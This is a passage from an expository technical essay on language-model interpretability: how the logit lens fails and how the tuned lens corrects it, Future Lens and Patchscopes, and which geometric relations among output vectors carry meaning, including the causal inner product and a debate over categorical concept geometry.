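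In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used a statistic, kurtosis, in place of a reader's first impression. Kurtosis is high if a vector gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. They compared neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 and 95% in OLMo. They then searched near each neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis. This search split a neuron with several themes into separate parts.

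To test each part, a language model described it from its top tokens and the texts that matched it best, then wrote some new texts that fit the description and some that did not. The part passed if the texts that fit activated the neuron more strongly than the others.

| Method | Llama 3.1, layer 18 | Gemma 2, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| High-kurtosis directions | 71% | 46% |
| Best sparse-autoencoder baseline | 49% | 34% |
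| Random baseline | 25% | 17% |

The descriptions drew on matching texts as well as tokens, so this is not a test of token lists alone. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a simpler way to split neurons in Gemma 2. They repeatedly took the top tokens from each neuron's own list, then masked them to reveal the next group. This method performed at or below chance.

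## Where the logit lens fails, and lenses trained to correct it, from 2023

The logit lens gives sensible guesses on GPT-2 but very few on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured these failures in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* and proposed the tuned lens to correct them. It inserts one trained step before the model's own last step. The training clearly improves the guesses, but it is harder to establish whether they still describe the layer they come from.

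### Unreadable layers and biased guesses

In the 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried to fix this by passing the intermediate state through the model's last layer before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues show this modified lens applied to the version with 2.7 billion weights, using text from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced transformers. Even with the modification, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, about two thirds of the way through the model.

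The logit lens fails differently on the multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token instead of a plausible continuation. GPT-2 may mostly avoid this problem because its first layer seems to recode the input.

Even where the guesses look sensible, the lens can favour some tokens over others regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final output, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. If the early layers only had less information about each context, a good lens would still produce averages that matched the final output's. In GPT-Neo they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits correspond to a factor of 16, so a token that the model gives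 an average probability of 5% might get only 0.3% from the lens. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion weights differ by 0.0068 bits.

The bias makes it risky to interpret a logit lens grid as showing a model gradually settling on a prediction. People who weigh evidence well can't predict which way their own opinion will move next, because if they could, they would already have moved it. But if we know that the lens gives "the" too low a probability in the middle layers, we can predict that this probability will rise towards the final layers, whatever the text is about. That rise is due to the lens's bias, not to evidence the model has gathered.

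### Representational drift

One explanation for why the logit lens works on GPT-2 but fails on a similar model is representational drift, a change from layer to layer in the directions that encode the same content. In the toy vocabulary, the state (1, 0.5) gives "cat" the highest logit. If an earlier layer stored the same content turned by 90 degrees, its state would be (−0.5, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit for (1, 0.5) | Logit for (−0.5, 1) |
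|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The lens now ranks "dog" first and "cat" last. The quarter turn loses no information, since the model's later layers could reverse it. The ranking is wrong only because we apply the output vectors too early.

A constant shift causes a similar problem. If the remaining layers add (1, −0.5) to every state, a state of (0, 1) at the earlier layer ends as (1, 0.5). Decoding (0, 1) directly gives "dog" a logit of 2 and "cat" a logit of 1. Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. If they add something on average, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix receive a vector unlike any they received in training.

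Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in real models by comparing the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers of the largest Pythia model. A covariance matrix records how much the states vary along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. Two dimensions with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate all later matrices. When these two are removed, the matrices become steadily less similar as the layers get further apart. In many models, the covariance also changes sharply at the last layer, the one the unembedding matrix was made for.

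This evidence for drift is indirect, since the covariance would also change if the layers kept every old direction and wrote new information into unused ones. The correction that the tuned lens learns for each layer gives a better test. When Belrose and colleagues used one layer's correction on another layer, the predictions became only modestly worse if the layers were neighbours, and more so if they were distant. The predictions also worsened more where the covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. So nearby layers seem to use nearly the same directions. This fits another of their experiments, in which deleting any single layer of a Pythia model except the first barely affected its predictions.

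### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. For the state h(l) after layer l, its output is

p(l) = softmax(W_U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The square matrix A(l) can rotate, stretch and skew the state, and the vector b(l) can supply what the remaining layers add on average. In the toy example, A would rotate the state back by a quarter turn and b would be (1, −0.5). Each layer has its own A and b. Training starts with an A that changes nothing and a b of zero, which makes the formula the ordinary logit lens.

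For the largest GPT-2, each map has about 2.6 million weights, while a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues tried training separate matrices and found that they needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

The training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only A and b, to minimise

KL(final output || lens output)

averaged over many positions in ordinary text. The target is the model's own output distribution, including its mistakes, and the word that actually came next plays no role. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens altogether. A full set of maps takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. The recipe is still in use: for *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained lenses on newer models with every setting from 2023 unchanged.

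In the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. Its results also varied less between models. In GPT-Neo, the bias largely disappeared, and the early layers that had given gibberish gave plausible words. For this family, however, the tuned lens also kept the model's last layer. On a small version of BLOOM, the tuned lens beat the logit lens with and without the last layer.

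These gains come partly from the training objective, which is to match the model's final output. The constant b alone can correct much of the bias by raising the scores of tokens that the logit lens scores too low. A low perplexity therefore shows that the state contains enough information for an affine map to predict the output well, but not that the model has already formed that prediction.

The maps also work on related models. A lens trained on the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna, and the two showed no significant difference on conversations. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make little change to the directions that the lens relies on.

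*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, reports that replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses had little effect on its results. This check was exploratory, with a single training run per lens.

### Do the lens and the model rely on the same features?

A trained map could pick up patterns in the hidden state that predict the output but that the model never uses. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output the most. Removing a direction means replacing every state's component along it with its average over the dataset. They then looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they removed each direction from the model's hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed.

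At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small influence on the model, but some had the reverse. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses some information that the lens does not.

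A second test measured whether the lens's predictions and the model's change in the same way. The researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer of a smaller Pythia model and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text chosen at random. If the replacement made "dog" more likely according to the lens, it should also make "dog" more likely in the model's final output. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

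### Linear shortcuts, Future Lens and Patchscopes

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used ordinary linear regression to fit a matrix that predicts the hidden state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one. The regression penalises errors in all 1,600 dimensions of the later state, including those that hardly affect the next word, while the tuned lens is trained only to match the model's output probabilities.

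Yom Din and colleagues needed only 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to fit the matrices for the largest GPT-2. In early layers, the shortcut's top token matched the model's final choice 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the shortcut beat decoding the state directly by over 20 percentage points. On BERT, direct decoding almost never found the final choice in the first ten layers. They also checked by hand whether the top five tokens fitted the sentence grammatically, for 50 sentences at every layer of BERT. The shortcut had a plausibility rate of 85.4%, compared with 52.8% for direct decoding.

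The shortcuts can also help a model save computation by stopping at an early layer when the answer already seems clear. With a 95% accuracy target, they let GPT-2 skip a further 7.9% of its layers compared with direct decoding.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the state at "in" might already contain information about "York". In one method, they used a linear map to predict the final state one position later from this state. In another, they moved the state into a different text and let the model continue from there, using all its remaining layers. They trained a ten-token prompt (a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to words) to make this second method work as well as possible.

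With the trained prompt, the model predicted the second token correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for predictions based on counts of which token follows which. The prompt worked best with states from the middle layers, while the immediate next token is easiest to decode at the end of the network. For layer 14 states at ordinary lower-case words, the prompt reached 51.9% and the linear map only 20.8%, so a linear map may miss much of what a state contains.

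The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because in that experiment the model also gets the correct first token, "New", in its text, and a language model that sees "New" will often continue with "York" anyway. The trained prompt followed by "New", without the transplanted state, would be a stricter baseline than word counts. All the test cases were positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which may make them easier than average.

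Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, generalise this transplant. The researcher copies a hidden state into a second prompt chosen to bring out a particular kind of information. To find the next-token prediction, the second prompt repeats random words in the form "cat → cat; 135 → 135; ?", and the copied state replaces the state at the question mark. The model then tends to name whatever token the state encodes. This needs no training. In four models with 6 to 13 billion weights, it matched the final prediction better than the logit lens and an affine map from layer 10 upwards, but not in earlier layers. (The affine map came from linear regression, so this was not a comparison with the tuned lens as Belrose and colleagues train it.)

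A different prompt makes the model describe the state in a sentence. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna. The model described Wales as a country in the United Kingdom when given states from the first two layers, a royal title by layer 4, and Diana herself by layer 6. A list of tokens from the logit lens probably wouldn't show this progression from the country to the person.

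The layers that run after the transplant make the method more powerful, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can also add information. When GPT-J's state for a company's name was transplanted into a prompt about chief executives, the model named the right person 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained classifier. But the state may only identify the company, and the later layers could supply the name. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, and several of the classifiers had very few examples to learn from.

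### Reading the answer or computing it

The same objection applies to the tuned lens, even though it skips the later layers, because it is trained only to predict the final output. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, for example, the logit lens showed GPT-2 Medium moving from "Poland" at layer 18 to "Warsaw" at layer 19. A tuned lens for layer 18 could learn that states encoding Poland and a question about capitals tend to end in "Warsaw". It would then show "Warsaw" at layer 18, before the model has retrieved it, and hide the intermediate step of "Poland".

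The usual reply is that an affine map is too simple to do the model's computation. A neuron can apply a rule only under certain conditions by staying inactive on most texts, but an affine map can't. Belrose and colleagues add that the lens is trained to match the model's own output instead of the true next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything the model hasn't.

Neither reply is sufficient, because an affine map can add up evidence, and that is sometimes enough to produce the right answer. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the map turns the direction for Poland into 2 points each for "Warsaw" and "Polish", and the direction for a question about capitals into 1 point for every capital. "Warsaw" gets 3 points, "Polish" 2 and "Beijing" 1, so the map ranks the capital of Poland first without any conditional rule. In 1,600 dimensions, training can set where the matrix sends each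 of up to 1,600 independent directions. The map probably won't learn the capital of every country, because it has to serve all kinds of text and is trained only briefly, but it is more likely to learn common associations.

As for the second reply, a model's knowledge includes what is stored in its later layers. Two models could be identical up to layer 18 but have later layers that give different capitals for Poland. Their states at layer 18 would be the same, so any accurate account of what those states contain should be the same too. Yet training would push their tuned lenses towards different answers. The logit lens would give the same output for both if they shared the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.

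The experiments don't show how much of this happens in practice. The correlation of 0.89 shows that the lens mostly uses information the model also uses, but a lens that predicts "Warsaw" from "Poland" would pass this test, because removing the direction for Poland would worsen the model's predictions too.

A less prominent result from the same paper is more worrying. Belrose and colleagues projected singular vectors of a small Pythia model's weights onto the vocabulary and scored how similar the top tokens were in meaning, using a separate set of word vectors. For one type of vector from the attention heads, the average scores were:

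| Lens | Real weights | Randomly shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 |

Shuffled weights scored as high with the tuned lens as real weights did with the logit lens, so the trained map evidently makes token lists more coherent regardless of its input. The gap between real and shuffled weights, which carries the information about the model, was hardly larger than with the logit lens.

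The ambiguity also affects individual examples. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where "the best of times" leads to "worst". The logit lens shows signs of "worst" only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens shows the first signs six layers earlier, and the paper concludes that the middle layers hold an abstract form of the answer in a rotated frame. But those layers could equally hold "best" and some sign of a coming contrast, from which the tuned lens predicts "worst".

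A trained lens can't always recover the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to its hidden state. A restricted tuned lens, which could rescale each dimension but not mix them, failed to decode the right answers from these vectors. In the best case, the share of correct answers among the top 50 tokens rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. Because this lens couldn't undo a rotation, a full tuned lens might have done better, either by reading the answers from the vectors or by guessing them.

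The tuned lens sometimes predicts better from a middle layer than the model does in its final output, which suggests that the lens does more than anticipate that output. Belrose and colleagues gave several models a few worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens did better at some middle layer than the model did at the end. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used text from an artificial random process whose true probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from the middle layers of a Gemma model were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was.

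The wrong-answer experiment is the stronger of these two. It suggests that the middle layers favour the right answer before later layers adopt the pattern of the bad examples, although the lens may have helped turn that tendency into a word. The result on the artificial process has a more ordinary explanation. A simple map fitted to a noisy target tends to capture the regular part and miss the noise, so its predictions can be closer to the truth than the target is.

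### Frequent words first

The question matters for one of the broadest claims made with the tuned lens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first released in 2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the lens to follow predictions through the largest GPT-2, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded the top token at every layer, and described the pattern as "guess-then-refine".

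After the first layer of Pythia, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, which are mostly punctuation and words like "the". In the final output, those ten made up about a third. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first in about 10% of passages in the early layers, and roughly four times as often in the final output.

Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of early top choices across all kinds of tokens and models, and choices made at deeper layers were replaced less often. In Pythia and Llama 3, later layers replaced about 80% of the first-layer choices that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly 100% of those outside the hundred most frequent.

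When a trained lens ranks frequent words first, they may come from the lens rather than the model. If a state contains no useful information, the lens minimises the KL divergence by outputting the average token frequencies, which it can do with the constant b alone. We would therefore expect "the" to come first at any layer the lens can't decode. In the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, such as "Garland" in nostalgebraist's plots.

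Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens caused this preference for frequent tokens. They found that its average probabilities for frequent tokens match those of the final output, but the lens is trained to produce this match, so it would occur whether or not the lens was responsible. They also argue that a biased lens would favour frequent tokens at all layers. This doesn't follow, because a lens needs to rely on token frequencies only where the hidden state contains little information about the final output.

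Their best check was to retrain the lens for Pythia with the contribution of "the" to the training objective reduced by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most common top prediction. A lens that had simply learned token frequencies should have ranked it much lower, so the early states probably do favour "the" to some extent, though the check covered only this one token. On a cautious reading, the whole result shows that the early states support little more than a guess based on frequency. It is less clear whether the model makes such a guess and later corrects it.

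The same caution applies to the finding that easy words appear early. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked first around layer 5 in both Pythia and Llama 3, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But a lens that ranks "the" first for most texts will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the", so the match may be a coincidence.

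Frequency is a less likely explanation for the results on facts. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token answer like "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text, so it needs fewer layers.

For multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens suggested that the models first rank all the permitted answers highly, such as A, B, C and D, and only later choose among them. To test this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from a question about the sentiment of a film review, where the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative", and copied it into the same layer during a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative"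 when it was copied into a late one. In three of the models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers at the top. In Llama 3 it didn't, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among the top answers.

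## Which distances between output vectors have meaning, from 2023

The logit lens compares hidden states with output vectors, whereas a map of the vocabulary compares output vectors with each other. A model's probabilities depend only on the dot products between hidden states and output vectors, so two models can make identical predictions even if the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together in one and far apart in the other.

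### Same probabilities, different angles

Suppose we add (3, 0) to every output vector in the toy vocabulary. With the hidden state (1, 0.5), every logit rises by 3. Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so "cat", "dog" and "the" keep their probabilities of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02. The probabilities also stay the same for any other hidden state, but the cosines between the output vectors change a great deal.

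| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| cat and the | −0.89 | 0.98 |
| dog and the | −0.45 | 0.89 |

"Cat" is now closer to "the" than to "dog". We can avoid this by first subtracting the average output vector, or by looking only at differences between output vectors, where the shift cancels.

Neither remedy helps against stretching. If we double the second coordinate of every original output vector and halve the second coordinate of every hidden state, all logits stay the same. "Cat" still gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5. But the cosine between the differences "cat" minus "dog" and "cat" minus "the" changes from 0.45 to −0.12. (Levy and Goldberg's two ways of splitting one table into word and context vectors raised the same problem for word2vec.)

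Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the general rule. For any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, we can replace

γ with Aγ + β, and h with A^(−T) h

where γ is an output vector, h is the hidden state after normalisation, and A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A. The two matrices cancel in every dot product, and β adds the same amount to all logits. In the largest GPT-2, A alone has 2.56 million numbers that we could choose freely. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues see no obvious reason why ordinary cosines should be meaningful.

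Some relations stay the same under all of these changes. If the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one version, it is parallel in every version, and a token halfway between two others stays halfway. Right angles, cosines and nearest neighbours generally change. Whether two steps are parallel therefore depends only on the model's behaviour, while a list of nearest neighbours also depends on which version we have.

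The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, is ambiguous for the same reason. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

### What normalisation, tying and weight decay fix

Real models have less freedom than this, because the final normalisation gives every hidden state the same length before the learned weights act on it. The toy states (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both have length 1.12. Halving their second coordinates gives (1, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with lengths 1.03 and 0.71, so these can't both be normalised states. If a model's states point in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections keep all the lengths equal, and these don't change angles.

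This argument applies to output vectors that already include the learned weights of the normalisation. In the raw matrix, those weights can absorb the stretching of any coordinate, so the cosines are still arbitrary, which is a reason to include the weights before measuring anything. Even then, the constraint can be weak, because if the states hardly vary along some direction, stretching it hardly affects their lengths. Also, an angle fixed by a rescaling formula doesn't have to mean anything.

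Weight tying also restricts the freedom. The shared matrix supplies the input vectors too, so adding (3, 0) to every output vector would change what the first layer receives. The layers could learn to correct for this, so tying makes some versions harder to reach but doesn't rule them out.

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, favours output vectors whose average is zero. In the toy vocabulary, the squared coordinates add up to 11 before the shift and 50 after it. Shifting the vectors so that their average is zero gives the lowest possible total, 6.7. Weight decay also discourages extreme stretching, because shrinking the output vectors requires larger hidden states, and therefore larger weights elsewhere. But the version with the smallest weights, which weight decay favours, may not be the one that best reflects meaning.

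### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park and colleagues instead choose a geometry based on how it should reflect meaning. They define a concept as anything that can change in the output while everything else stays the same, such as a person's gender or the language of the text. The two words in a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen", differ in only one concept. If the difference between the two output vectors points the same way for every pair that differs in a given concept, that direction represents the concept.

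Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable.

We can see why the choice of geometry matters by giving these four words two-dimensional output vectors. The last two columns show how much each logit changes when we add a vector to the hidden state.

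| Token | Output vector | Adding (1, 0) | Adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages. We can use this step to measure the concept, because its dot product with the hidden state is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king", and likewise of "reine" over "roi". But adding (1, 0) to the hidden state to make the output female also makes "roi" more likely relative to "king", so the output becomes more French. Adding (1, −1) instead changes the gender without changing the language, so the direction for steering a concept can differ from the direction for measuring it.

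A causal inner product multiplies two differences between output vectors and gives zero whenever they represent causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that its matrix turns the direction used to measure a concept into the direction used to steer it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this unification of measurement and steering a central theoretical contribution of their paper.

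To find the matrix, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept tells us nothing about the value of a separable one. If we learn that a random word is French, for example, we don't learn whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between output vectors and C is the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary's output vectors. For the four words above, C⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1). An equivalent procedure is whitening, which transforms the output vectors until their covariance is the same in all directions, and then uses the ordinary dot product.

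This formula solves the problem of stretching. Any matrix A changes u, v and C in ways that cancel, so all versions of a model with the same predictions give the same result. But the theory also allows other formulas, because it leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. The proof also requires as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions. Later work has still adopted the formula's approach. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to put contexts and tokens in one space.

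### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and output vectors of 4,096 dimensions. Of their 27 concepts, 16 concern inflection or word formation. The rest concern meaning, language, capitalisation and word frequency.

| Concept | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | album, albums | 63 |
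| Verb to past form | accept, accepted | 47 |
| Adjective to comparative | bad, worse | 19 |
| Pronoun to possessive | he, his | 4 |
| English to French | April, avril | 46 |
| Country to capital | Austria, Vienna | 15 |
| Thing to part | bus, seats | 13 |
| Male to female | actor, actress | 11 |

For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs with the same concept and measured how well the pair's own difference lined up with this average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, real pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was the step from a thing to one of its parts, such as from "bus" to "seats", perhaps because a thing has many parts. This test gives better evidence for consistent steps than the standard analogy test, because it uses only differences, so a good result can't come from picking a word's nearest neighbour.

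The directions of most concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. This is less impressive, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of only about ±0.016. The exceptions are more informative. Verb forms overlapped with each other, as did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, where both languages have similar rules for capital letters.

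The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, though it gave some odd results. The direction for word frequency overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts, and the step from English to French hardly overlapped with the step from French to German. The causal inner product largely corrected both problems.

On Gemma-2B, a small Google model with tied input and output matrices, the ordinary dot product failed to capture meaning and the causal one still worked. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because tying gives the origin of the space a meaning. But the origin cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, so it can't be the direct cause. Perhaps using the matrix for input as well stretches it in directions that have little to do with prediction.

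For measurement, they used the direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone. It distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. For steering, they added the gender direction to the final hidden state of "Long live the". Increasing its strength changed the top prediction from "king" to "Queen" and then "queen". For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top prediction eventually became "woman", with "queen" second.

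They tried 15 such contexts, but the tests aren't independent, because only the unembedding matrix comes after the steered state. Adding a given vector therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by exactly the same amount in every context. The strength of the evidence depends on how many word pairs share a direction, and some concepts had only a few.

The method is also limited to words that are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no output vector of its own. The French words "bas" and "est" have output vectors, but share them with the first pieces of "basalt" and "estuary". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that a concept like truthfulness has no word pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender,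 but they are also different playing cards.

### Animals, mammals and birds

Many ordinary categories have no counterfactual pairs either. No word is just like "dog" except for not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents "animal" as a vector whose dot product is the same positive number with every animal token and zero with all other tokens. The paper uses whitened output vectors throughout.

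If we add the vector for "animal" to a hidden state, the logits of all animals rise equally, so the odds of "dog" over "eagle" don't change. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" must therefore be at right angles to the vector for "animal". Suppose "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1). "Bird" minus "mammal" is (0, −1, 1), which is at right angles to "animal", and so is "mammal" minus "animal", which is (0, 1, 0). "Mammal" and "bird" still have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal part. The theory also predicts that the members of a natural category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

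The researchers tested this on Gemma-2B with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out members' scores dropped to about 0.

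Each category therefore has a direction that also applies to words not used in the estimate. But the word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "dogs" could be in the 70% and "Dog" in the 30%, which makes the test easier than it looks.

They also added the difference vector between two broad categories to the hidden state and measured how this changed the log-odds between those categories and between two narrower ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over pairs of tokens.

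| Step added | Change for that step | Narrower contrast | Change for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly changed on average, as predicted, but the changes varied between individual words. A standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in the odds of one particular reptile over one particular mammal. The averages are also small partly because the estimation method is designed to find directions along which all words in a category have similar values.

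Finally, the researchers compared each category's vector with the difference between a subcategory's vector and the category's own. For example, they compared "animal" with "mammal" minus "animal". The cosine similarities were close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy.

### Orthogonality from random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on other word lists. The plots looked much the same for emotions, even though the researchers had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The plots also looked much the same for nonsense categories that mixed words like "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and for animal categories in a random, untrained matrix. The researchers conclude that the right angles and simplices are trivial consequences of whitening and the large number of dimensions.

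Whitening can remove all differences in distance between tokens, as the toy vocabulary shows. Unless they lie on one line, three tokens in two dimensions always form an equilateral triangle after whitening, so "cat" ends up exactly as far from "dog" as from "the". Golechha and colleagues make a similar argument for any model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. In such a model, every invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem about right angles.

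Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't push all of its tokens equally far apart. Random directions in that many dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence. The simplices are weaker evidence still, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Their size may be more informative than their shape. A reader of *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language*, a shorter first version of the criticism, repeated the experiment with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also found simplices, but smaller ones than the animals formed.

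The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which reports triangles and tetrahedra for groups of languages in Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The paper also finds that the geometry reflects how similar the languages are, which is better evidence of a meaningful map.

Kiho Park, first author on both papers about linear representations, replied in the comments that the plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimate of the vector for joy. When he estimated the vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, so they are weakly similar instead of orthogonal or opposite. This fits the argument from next-token prediction that words should be close if they fill the same gaps, as "joy" and "sadness" often do. It doesn't remove the critics' practical concern that we can't make a text sadder by steering it away from joy if opposites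 don't point in opposite directions.

Park also agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper includes several. In one, the researchers replaced each category's true parent with a random category. The cosines were then far from zero, which they took as a sign that the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the right angles. But we would expect this result for any unrelated vectors. If p and c are orthogonal and equally long, c minus p has a cosine of −0.71 with p, because it contains −p.

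In another baseline, the output vectors were shuffled among the tokens, and the right angles remained. To see why, suppose the shuffled vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. With ten animals, the squared length of the "animal" vector is 1/10. If four of the ten are mammals, the dot product of the "animal" and "mammal" vectors is also 1/10. "Mammal" minus "animal" is therefore exactly orthogonal to "animal", whatever the words mean, because the mammals are a subset of the animals.

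The most useful control removes this effect. The researchers estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed close to zero. With shuffled vectors, a category's estimate depends entirely on which words are sampled. The real vectors in a category have something in common, so different samples give similar estimates.

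So the criticism holds for the plots and simplices, but not for the finding that WordNet categories have their own directions. The most direct evidence for that finding is the test on held-out words, which random categories failed. The right angles add little evidence, because they follow from the theorem once such directions exist.

### Why training might produce parallel steps

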